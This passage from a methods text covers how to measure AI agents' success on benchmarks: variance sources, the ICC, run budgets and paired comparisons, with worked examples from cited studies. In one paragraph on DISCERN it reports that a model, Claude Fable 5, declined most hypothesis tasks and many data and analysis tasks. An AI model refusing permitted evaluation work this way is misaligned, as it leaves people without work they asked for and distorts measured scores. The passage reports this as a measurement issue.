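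The method is hardest to interpret when every milestone run fails. Multiplying the milestone success rates then gives zero, although a few failures can't prove that success is impossible. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues considered a task with four milestones and ten failed runs at each. They calculated how many further attempts at individual milestones the agent could make while its chance of finishing the task stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit was 169 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it kept its progress.

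An agent that keeps a working container after a failed attempt to use the software is closer to the second case. Both limits also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed from the states it reaches itself than from the prepared ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the milestone runs do not test this assumption.

### Separate levels in DISCERN

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests stages of scientific work separately and does not treat the results as an end-to-end rate. It has 79 tasks on preparing data, 102 on checking an analysis and 22 on forming a hypothesis. All use real life-science datasets, some with faults that the researchers added. An agent's output never passes to the next stage. For the hypothesis tasks, the agent receives evidence from reference analyses, so a mistake in preparing data can't affect its later scores.

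Across eight models, agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations at the data level, 34.2% at the analysis level and 0.6% at the hypothesis level. The product of these rates, about 0.12%, is not a meaningful estimate of success across all three levels, because the levels contain different tasks and a hypothesis can be useful without a perfect score. Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that testing the levels separately does not show whether an agent can do research from beginning to end.

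They do combine the levels into one score for each scientific field, using the *geometric mean*, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Scores of 90, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of about 63 but a geometric mean of about 43, so strong results at two levels can't fully make up for a weak result at the third. The scores being multiplied are points for partial credit, not chances of success.

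The separate scores show differences that the combined score hides. Among the ranked models, GPT-6 Astra scored highest on data preparation and hypotheses, while Claude Opus 5 scored highest on analysis.

Giving agents the same inputs doesn't make their scores comparable if one of them declines some tasks. Claude Fable 5 answered 108 of the 181 data and analysis tasks and only 2 of the 22 hypothesis tasks. On the tasks it answered, it averaged 83.8 for analysis and 76.1 for hypotheses, above every ranked model at both levels. Like agent A's apply rate, these averages leave out the tasks it never attempted. Huang and colleagues excluded it from the ranking because its coverage was incomplete.

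## Why identical runs give different results

The same agent can pass one run and fail the next, whether testers score one phase or a whole task. Results can differ because of random word choice, rounding in the software that runs the model, changes in the outside world, limits on memory and time, and the grader. More runs reduce the error from some of these sources, but others bias every run in the same way, so a tester could repeat a task a hundred times and get a precise but wrong success rate.

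### Random sampling

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every candidate for the next token a score z, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and uses those probabilities to draw one at random. At temperature T, a token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The first has a 62% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1 and 70% at 0.6, the setting Lyu and colleagues used. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

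At 0.6, then, the second token still appears in 30% of draws, and every later step builds on the choice.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much this affects scores on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two harnesses, at each model's recommended temperature and at 0, for 12 configurations. They ran each configuration for ten *rounds*, each with one attempt at all 500 tasks, or 60,000 runs in total. The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points mentioned earlier is the gap between the best and worst rounds of the same configuration. For example, with the R2E-Gym harness and a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, but single rounds ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

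### Variation at temperature 0

If sampling were the only cause, every round at temperature 0 would give the same score. The table shows the standard deviation of the ten round scores, in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
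| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

There is no sign that temperature 0 made the scores more stable, since their spread did not fall in any of the six pairs. The increases in spread may be chance, because a standard deviation from ten rounds is uncertain by about a quarter.

Rounding is one reason identical runs give different results. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Serving software processes several requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. Bjarnason and colleagues ran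 two of the models on local servers and used the third through its developer's hosted service, and scores varied between runs in both settings.

Temperature 0 can also lower the success rate. In the nano-agent harness, DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, though Devstral-2's hardly changed. To learn how an agent will perform in use, testers should therefore test it at the temperature its users will use.

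### Two runs that part at token 94

Bjarnason and colleagues also found the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. Both are very early in runs of thousands of tokens.

In one example, Qwen3-32B attempted the same task twice at temperature 0. The task was from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent had to change the Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

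In the first run, the agent then guessed the file's name and searched only that file. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, so the run failed. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, looked at more of the surrounding code, found the correct place and passed.

The example shows how a trivial difference in wording can lead the agent to run a different command and get different information. It does not prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, because the runs could also have differed by chance at many later points. To test whether it did, researchers could restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the two success rates.

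### Repeats on setup and multi-step tasks

SWE-bench Verified supplies a working environment, so it doesn't test installation. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 148 C and C++ projects to compile, each in a fresh container with a fresh copy of the code. A run passed if it produced every program file on a list that experts had prepared for that project. The paper's own agent, using GPT-4o, scored 54.7%, 45.6% and 58.8% in three rounds, an average of 53.0% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

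Zhang and colleagues give two explanations. First, when the agent starts by reading a project's documentation, it may follow different links each time and find different build instructions. Second, random differences in the model's output accumulate over many rounds of trial and error.

Both explanations fit individual projects, but good luck on some projects should partly cancel bad luck on others. If the 148 results in a round were independent, the standard deviation of the round scores could not exceed about 4.1 points. Three rounds are too few to be sure that the true standard deviation is higher, since luck alone could produce a spread of 6.8 points up to about 7% of the time. But the agent also averaged 4.8 repair attempts per project in the worst round and 8.4 in the best. A difference that large over 148 projects suggests that something affected whole rounds, such as a change in the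 hosted model.

Results on a single task can vary far more between runs than the average over a benchmark. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on a SaaS-Bench task about an employee's grievance. The task involved personnel records, expenses, follow-up tasks and an event booking, and the model earned 0, 6 and 19 of the 28 available points. On the expense claim described earlier, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. These cases may not be typical.

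Shi and colleagues restored the applications to the same state before each run, so data left behind by earlier runs can't explain the variation. They attribute it to early decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. When steps are limited, an agent that spends 50 of them on an unfamiliar form may have too few left to finish the task. A small detour can therefore make a run fail, and longer tasks give the agent more chances to take one.

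### Changes in the outside world

An agent that uses the internet may find something different on each run. GitHub's search results change as people add projects. Packages and websites can also change, as they did for some of the defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

These changes often affect many runs at once. If a new package version breaks the photo-restoration software on Tuesday, all five of Wednesday's runs may fail. A tester who saw only those five results would think the agent could never do the task.

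Hosted models can change in the same way. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They kept the ag versions and model names constant and blocked all network access except to the model. They still couldn't control which build of the model ran, how busy the service was or how it routed requests. They count any such changes as part of the variation they measured.

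Testers can't block the network for an agent like GitAgent, which has to search GitHub. They could instead save one day's search results and packages and serve the same copies to every run. The agent's results would then be more repeatable, but they would describe its performance with that day's GitHub.

### Limits on memory and time

A container has two memory settings: the amount the system reserves for it and the amount at which the system kills it. If the two are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have passed. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) describes runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource settings, with the same model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting enforced each task's recommended memory and processor allowance as a hard limit, and the most generous had no limit.

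The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

The fall in errors doesn't explain most of the gain. Between the strictest setting and three times the recommended resources, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate changed by no more than chance could explain. Many of the runs that crashed would probably have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The extra memory must have let agents solve tasks in ways they couldn't before.

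One task, for example, is to fit a statistical model. Some language models start by installing several large data-science packages, which works when memory is plentiful but uses up a small amount before the fitting begins. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight memory limit would therefore favour the second approach in every run, and could change which language model ranks first.

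The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it has not tested other companies' models as thoroughly. It also has the impression, which it has not measured, that pass rates change with the time of day, perhaps because busy services respond more slowly. It recommends setting the kill limit far enough above the reserved amount to absorb spikes, but not so far that scores rise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met both conditions.

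The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, but the maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed 8, so the resource settings may not be the only reason. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

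The new version also has rules for when old results remain valid. If the maintainers change a task's instructions or resources, testers have to rerun the agents. If the maintainers change only the test of success, testers can regrade the saved work.

### Variation from the grader

Regrading saved work also shows how much of the variation comes from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 258 tasks that involve reading images and operating simulated phone apps. One language model plays the user and another judges whether the agent succeeded. The researchers repeated the whole test three times for two agents. They also had the judge grade one fixed set of runs three times. The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate in percentage points.

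| What they repeated | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| Only the judging | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Repeating the whole test should produce more variation, because it includes new judgments as well as new runs. If the two sources are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

variance of whole test = variance from runs + variance from judging

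For GPT-5.4, this gives 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, so the runs alone would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, less than the judge's 0.95. For Kimi K2.6, the subtraction gives a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. Three repeats are too few to separate the two sources precisely, but judging could account for much of the variation in these scores.

Code usually grades more consistently. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored each delivered program by how well its predictions separated late flights from on-time ones, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained and rescored the same program, its score changed by no more than about 0.0002. Scores from different runs of the same agent and model typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, about 50 times as large.

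Repeated judgments don't reveal whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In a sample of 100 runs, Ma and colleagues' usual judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 34, while most human graders passed 44. They regraded the runs of ten models with two other judges, and all ten scored higher with both. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, scored 48.8% with the usual judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5-397B. The order of the models hardly changed, so a strict judge can rank agents well even when it understates all their success rates.

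### What more runs can and cannot average out

The sources affect GitAgent's four phases differently.

| Source | Phases it affects most | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and rounding | All four | Averages out |
| GitHub results, packages and online data | Search, setup and apply | Averages out only across different dates |
| Changes in a hosted model | All four | Averages out only across different dates |
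| Memory, disk and time limits | Setup, apply and store | Random spikes average out, but a limit that is always too low does not |
| Model judge | Any phase it grades, usually apply | Inconsistent verdicts average out, but strictness or leniency does not |

A source of variation can be present in a phase without changing that phase's result. In GitAgent's photo-restoration runs, for example, differences in wording never led the agent to the wrong repository, but more than a third of the runs failed later.

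Dates matter because rounds on the same day share that day's conditions. Let σ_d be the standard deviation between days and σ_r the standard deviation between rounds on the same day. If testers spread R rounds evenly over D days, the standard error of the average score is:

√(σ_d²/D + σ_r²/R)

Suppose σ_d is 3 percentage points and σ_r is 4. Twenty rounds on one day have a standard error of √(9/1 + 16/20), or about 3.1 points. Spreading the same 20 rounds evenly over four days reduces it to about 1.7. A tester who ran all 20 rounds on one day and used the usual formula would calculate 4/√20, or about 0.9, and be far too confident in the result.

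An error that affects every round equally doesn't appear in the formula. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If the 23 missing tasks were unusually hard, the score would be too high in every round. To find such errors, testers have to change the conditions, for example by raising the memory limit or comparing the judge's decisions with people's.

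### Making runs independent

Two runs of a task are independent if, once the agent's success rate on that task is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Independence requires a fresh container for each run, and the agent must also have no access to conversations or notes from earlier runs.

If GitAgent's store carries over between runs, the results are no longer independent, and the success rate rises even though the agent is no better at installing software. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of installing Sniffles and always saves a successful installation. If the store is emptied before each run, 60% of runs will have working software on average. If the store carries over, the second run has working software unless both attempts have failed, a chance of 1 − 0.4², or 84%. By the fifth run the chance is 99%, and the average over five runs is 87%.

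Testers who are not measuring reuse should empty the store before every run, even when the task changes, because several GitAgent queries use the same repository.

Simultaneous runs can also affect one another. Agents that share a machine compete for memory and processor time, and if they use the same model service, one agent's requests can slow another's. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each run its own container with a fixed allowance. In their larger experiments, every machine ran every combination of agent and model, so a slow machine could not put one combination at a disadvantage.

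If one agent does all its runs on Monday and another does all its runs on Tuesday, a change in GitHub or the model service can look like a difference between the agents. Alternating between the agents on each of several days keeps their conditions similar and shows how much results vary from day to day.

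## How many tasks and runs are needed

NIST distinguishes two questions a benchmark can answer, and the number of tasks and runs needed depends on which one it has to answer. The *fixed-benchmark question* is how well an agent does on exactly the tasks in the benchmark. It suits a team that has 30 recurring requests and wants to know whether an agent can handle them. Most readers of a published score want an answer to the *task-population question*, which is how well the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind.

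### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, an agent runs each of them R times, and its chance of success on task i is pᵢ. A single pass-or-fail result on that task has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 if pᵢ is 0.5 and zero if the agent always passes or always fails. Averaging R independent runs divides this variance by R.

The score is the average of the N task averages. Let σ_w² be the average run-to-run variance, which is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks. For this fixed set of tasks, the variance of the score is σ_w²/(NR).

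For the task-population question, the tasks are themselves a sample, and a different sample might have been easier or harder. Let σ_b² be the variance of pᵢ between tasks. Averaging over N tasks divides it by N, but running the same tasks again doesn't reduce it. The full variance is therefore:

variance of the mean score = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R) / N

The fixed-benchmark question keeps only the σ_w² term, and the task-population question keeps both. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

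The two variances add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. The two agents described earlier, one that always passes the same six of ten tasks and one with a 60% chance on each, both have a total of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the consistent agent all of it is task-to-task variance, and for the erratic one all of it is run-to-run variance. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share that comes from differences between tasks:

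ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

It is 1 for the consistent agent and 0 for the erratic one.

The table shows standard errors, in percentage points, for an agent with a 60% success rate and an ICC of 0.744, which give a σ_b² of about 0.179 and a σ_w² of about 0.061.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
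| 30 | 5 | 150 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With 30 tasks, going from 5 runs per task to 100 makes the result for those tasks much more precise but hardly changes the precision for similar tasks. Spreading the same 150 runs over 150 tasks, instead of running 30 tasks 5 times each, halves the error for similar tasks without making the result for the tested tasks less precise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If testers spread a fixed total of B runs over N tasks, the variance is σ_b²/N + σ_w²/B, and only the first term depends on N. In the paper's example, where σ_b² is five times σ_w², 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over 10.

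A common mistake is to treat all 150 runs of 30 tasks as independent results, which gives a standard error of √(0.24/150), or 4.0 points. The correct standard error is 2 points when estimating the success rate on these 30 tasks, and 8 points when generalizing to other tasks of this kind.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but GitAgent's 30 queries aren't, because they come from only four repositories. If an agent can't install Qlib, it fails all eight Qlib queries. Suppose half of the task-to-task variance in the example comes from differences between repositories, and the 30 queries are spread evenly over the four. The standard error for tasks of this kind with five runs is then √(0.089/4 + 0.089/30 + 0.061/150), or about 16 points instead of 8. Adding queries about the same four repositories could never bring it below about 15 points, so adding repositories would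 reduce the error more.

### How much repetition can improve a score

The ICC of 0.744 comes from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 16 language models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site that checks programming exercises with hidden tests. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. The ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and 0.744 is the median for 14 of the models. The researchers left the other two out of the summary because the settings for those models were inconsistent or could not be controlled.

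On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Unlimited runs per problem, instead of one, would reduce the variance from σ_b² + σ_w² to σ_b², which multiplies the standard error by the square root of the ICC. The median model's ICC was 0.744, which has a square root of 0.86, so its confidence interval for problems of this kind could narrow by at most 14%. This maximum ranged from 2% to 23% across models. Even with five runs per problem, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking could not be told apart.

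These figures come from a single benchmark on which each model answered in a single reply, without tools, at a temperature of 0.3. GitAgent issued long series of commands at a temperature of 0.6, which gave its runs more chances to diverge. Zhou and colleagues point out that most of their problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model. A benchmark with more tasks of medium difficulty would have a lower ICC, and repeating runs would help more.

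Agents that use tools have lower ICCs in some tests. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models with web search 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants with three levels of difficulty. The table adds the largest fraction by which unlimited runs could narrow the interval, 1 − √ICC.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o: success rate | ICC | Most it could narrow | GPT-5: success rate | ICC | Most it could narrow |
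|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 25% | 62.3% | 0.774 | 12% |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 19% | 54.2% | 0.745 | 14% |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 45% | 44.2% | 0.629 | 21% |

On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require information from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models and search settings.

The SWE-bench Verified scores from Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the ICC for coding agents. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness had a success rate of 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds of 500 tasks. If results on different tasks are independent, σ_w² is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so the ICC is about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.74 for Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only ten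 rounds, but they suggest that the ICC can differ considerably between agents doing the same kind of work.

A higher ICC does not necessarily mean an agent is more consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as more consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions because its ICC is twice as high. But their figures imply a run-to-run variance of about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o almost always failed, so its results could not vary much. GPT-5's ICC was higher because its success rate differed much more between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC rises too, but this rule would reject some real improvements. For example, an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more useful but less predictable.

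### Estimating the variances from a pilot

A pilot with two or three runs per task is enough for a first estimate of both variances. Suppose an agent runs ten tasks three times each. It passes five tasks in all three runs, two tasks in two runs, one task in one run and two tasks in none.

For each task, the estimated variance of a single run is p̂(1 − p̂) × R/(R − 1), where p̂ is the observed success rate. For the three tasks with mixed results this is 0.222 × 3/2 = 0.333, and for the other seven it is zero. The average over the ten tasks is σ_w² = 0.10.

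The variance of the ten observed success rates is 0.173. This overestimates σ_b² because the observed rates also include chance variation between runs. Subtracting σ_w²/R, or 0.033, leaves σ_b² = 0.14. The ICC is then 0.14/0.24, or about 0.58.

Leaving out the subtraction makes the ICC estimate too high when there are few runs. Mustahsan and colleagues left it out, and their estimates fell as they added runs, for example from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64 for GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions. Most of the fall comes from the missing subtraction, though they conclude that the ICC needs 8 to 16 runs to stabilize, and about 32 on hard questions. Adding half the run-to-run variance back to the 64-run estimates reproduces five of their six two-run estimates to within 0.01.

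Zhou and colleagues did make the subtraction. When they predicted the ICC on half of their problems from two or three runs on the other half, the average error was about 0.1. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08, because the rest came from having different problems in each half.

### Spending a budget on tasks or runs

If new tasks cost nothing, one run each on as many tasks as possible gives the most precise answer to the task-population question. But someone has to write each task, solve it and test the phase checks. Let c_t be the cost of preparing a task and c_r the cost of one run. A budget B then pays for N = B/(c_t + R·c_r) tasks, and the variance of the score is:

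(σ_b² + σ_w²/R)(c_t + R·c_r) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term that grows with R, σ_b²·c_r·R, and one that shrinks, σ_w²·c_t/R. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of runs per task:

R* = √[(σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_t/c_r)]

Zhou and colleagues found a median variance ratio σ_w²/σ_b² of 0.34. If preparing a task costs as much as 25 runs, R* is √(0.34 × 25), or about 2.9, so three runs per task is best. The next table uses the variances from the earlier example and a fixed budget equal to the cost of 840 runs.

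| Runs per task | Tasks the budget pays for | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 28 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 24 | 8.8 |

The differences are small, so testers don't need to know the costs exactly. Five runs per task, as in the GitAgent experiment, is reasonable at these prices, and would be optimal if one task cost as much as about 73 runs.

A less consistent agent needs more runs per task. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the variance ratio is about 2.3, and the same prices give an R* between 7 and 8. R* is lower when runs are more expensive relative to new tasks. If each run requires renting a GPU for hours and a new task costs only as much as three runs, R* at a ratio of 0.34 is about 1. Testers might still do two runs per task, since they can't estimate run-to-run variance from one.

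### When an ICC compares something other than tasks

Some studies report an ICC for a different grouping, and using it in these formulas would give the wrong number of runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. For each task, the agent had to find a suitable specialist model among several supplied ones and use it correctly, much as GitAgent's work requires. They varied the language model, the time limit, the information in the prompt and two other settings, and ran each of 432 configurations five times per task.

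The ICC here is the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between configurations, with the task held constant. It was 39.4% over all completed runs on three of the tasks, and 46.1% over runs that clearly beat a trivial answer. More than half the variation was therefore between repeated runs of the same configuration. In 42% of cases, a configuration finished some of its five runs but not others.

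The reliability of an average over R runs is the share of variance in such averages that reflects real differences between configurations. It equals R × ICC / (1 + (R − 1) × ICC). Reaching the customary value of 0.8 takes 4.7 runs per configuration for genuine attempts and 6.2 for all completed runs, so the researchers advise doing about five.

The number of runs needed depends on how different the configurations are. On a set of astronomy questions, nearly all configurations relied on the same weak specialist model and got similar scores, so reaching a reliability of 0.8 among genuine attempts would take 54 runs. Even a reliability of 0.8 leaves individual scores uncertain. On the galaxy task, the 95% interval for a single configuration's score after five runs extended in each direction by an average of 92% of the distance between a trivial score and the specialist's score.

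*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined public leaderboard rankings on nine benchmarks. The reliability of the rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents (model plus harness). For the underlying models, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, because a model that does well in one harness may do worse in another. Most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses.

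Even unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. A tester who wants to claim that one model is better than another at installing software, whatever the harness, therefore has to test more harnesses. Spreading tasks over different benchmarks also helps with broad claims. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.75 for tasks spread over nine benchmarks and 0.44 for the same number of tasks from one benchmark. Leaderboards rarely include repeated runs, so this analysis can't show how much of the remaining error more runs would remove.

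### Runs needed to compare two agents

Suppose testers compare two agents on the same fixed tasks. Each agent attempts every task once per round for n rounds, and its round scores have a standard deviation of σ. Each agent's average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

Testers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal agents, which means the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also usually want an 80% chance, called the *power* of the test, of detecting a real difference of size δ. The observed difference will itself vary around δ, and it has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The real difference therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

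δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the lowest, middle and highest standard deviations they had observed.

| Standard deviation between rounds | Runs per task to detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 | 2 | 1 |
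| 1.5 points | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points | 51 | 13 | 3 |

At the middle value, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes 9 runs per task for each agent, or 9,000 runs in total. Detecting 1 point takes four times as many. Reducing the risk of a false alarm from 5% to 1% raises the runs per task to 14 for 2 points and 53 for 1 point. The smallest numbers in the table are optimistic because the formula assumes that testers already know σ, and one or two rounds can't confirm it.

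Round scores are noisier on a small benchmark. If 30 tasks have the same mix of difficulty as the 500, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(500/30), from 1.5 to about 6.1 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points then takes 6 runs per task for each agent, and detecting 5 points takes 24. With five runs of 30 queries, as in the GitAgent experiment, testers could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

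For the fixed-benchmark question, only the total number of runs matters. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,500 runs per agent, whether the benchmark has 30 tasks or 500. Adding tasks does make the result apply to more of the work users care about.

### What pairing by task gains

Two agents being compared should always run the same tasks. A comparison on a fixed benchmark requires this by definition. Using the same tasks also removes much of the uncertainty when estimating how the agents differ on the wider task population, because a difficult set of tasks lowers both scores and the effect mostly cancels out in the difference.

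A *paired comparison* uses the difference between the agents on each task. Let σ_diff² be the variance between tasks of the difference in the agents' chances of success. If both agents have the same run-to-run variance, the variance of the average difference is:

(σ_diff² + 2σ_w²/R) / N

With the variances from the earlier example, 30 tasks per agent and five runs per task, the standard error of the difference between two agents is 11.3 points if each agent has its own set of tasks. If they share the tasks, and the correlation between their chances of success across tasks is 0.9, σ_diff² is 2 × 0.179 × 0.1, or 0.036, and the standard error falls to 4.5 points.

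Pairing also makes repetition more useful. The paired standard error would be 7.3 points with one run per task, and five runs reduce it by 38%. For a single agent's score, five runs reduced the standard error only from 8.9 to 8.0 points. Pairing cancels most of the differences between tasks, so most of the remaining error comes from variation between runs.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, in paired comparisons on many benchmarks, run-to-run noise was usually larger than task noise. The next table gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when a model solves about half of them. "Averaged" means that each model attempted each problem many times.

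| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang compared two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. In a paired comparison of single runs, they differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to be convincing. Averaging each task's results over five successive stages of training raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

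The pattern has exceptions. On a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, run-to-run noise was larger than task noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. Wang's rule of thumb for one run per task is that the standard error of a paired difference is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the success rate and N is the number of tasks. For 30 tasks and a success rate of 60%, that is about 9 percentage points, so two agents would have to differ by about 18 points for one run per task to distinguish them.

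### Running only part of a benchmark

Testers sometimes stop early when one agent is clearly ahead. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed benchmark results in random order to find how many tasks were needed to match the full benchmark's verdict on which of two agents scored higher. A partial run counted as enough if it gave the wrong verdict in at most 5% of cases in each direction, covered every group of tasks and left at most 25% of the comparisons undecided.

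AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, needed 15% of its tasks, and the customer-service benchmark tau-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and the smaller SWE-bench Lite fell short even at 95%, mainly because too many comparisons remained undecided. The percentages depend on which agents are on the leaderboard, because agents with similar scores take more tasks to tell apart. Requiring a lead of 5 or 10 points instead of any lead reduced the number of tasks needed on SWE-bench Lite.

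Huang makes no claim about new tasks. The method also treats full-run results as correct, so a partial run that disagrees with a full run counts as wrong even if the full run was lucky. Testers who need to save money could use the method to drop obviously weaker agents early, then run the full benchmark on the rest.

### Starts needed for late phases

Observing the apply phase 100 times takes about 122 runs (100/0.82) if 82% of runs pass setup, as in the recount of the GitAgent results, and about 334 if 30% do.

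These are averages, so about half the time the runs would yield fewer than 100 observations. If runs are independent, testers who want to be 95% sure of at least 100 observations need about 130 runs in the first case and 380 in the second.

Adding runs doesn't help measure a phase on tasks where the agent never reaches it. Suppose an agent always installs the software for 9 of 30 tasks and never for the other 21. Its setup rate is 30%, so 334 runs will produce about 100 observations of the apply phase, but all of them will come from the same nine tasks. Starting each run in a container with the software already installed solves this problem. Every run then reaches the apply phase, so 100 runs are enough to produce 100 observations.

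If two agents being compared pass setup at different rates, the one that fails more often needs more runs to give an equally precise apply rate. Testers should therefore base the number of runs on how often the weaker agent reaches the latest phase they want to compare.

### Extra runs where outcomes vary

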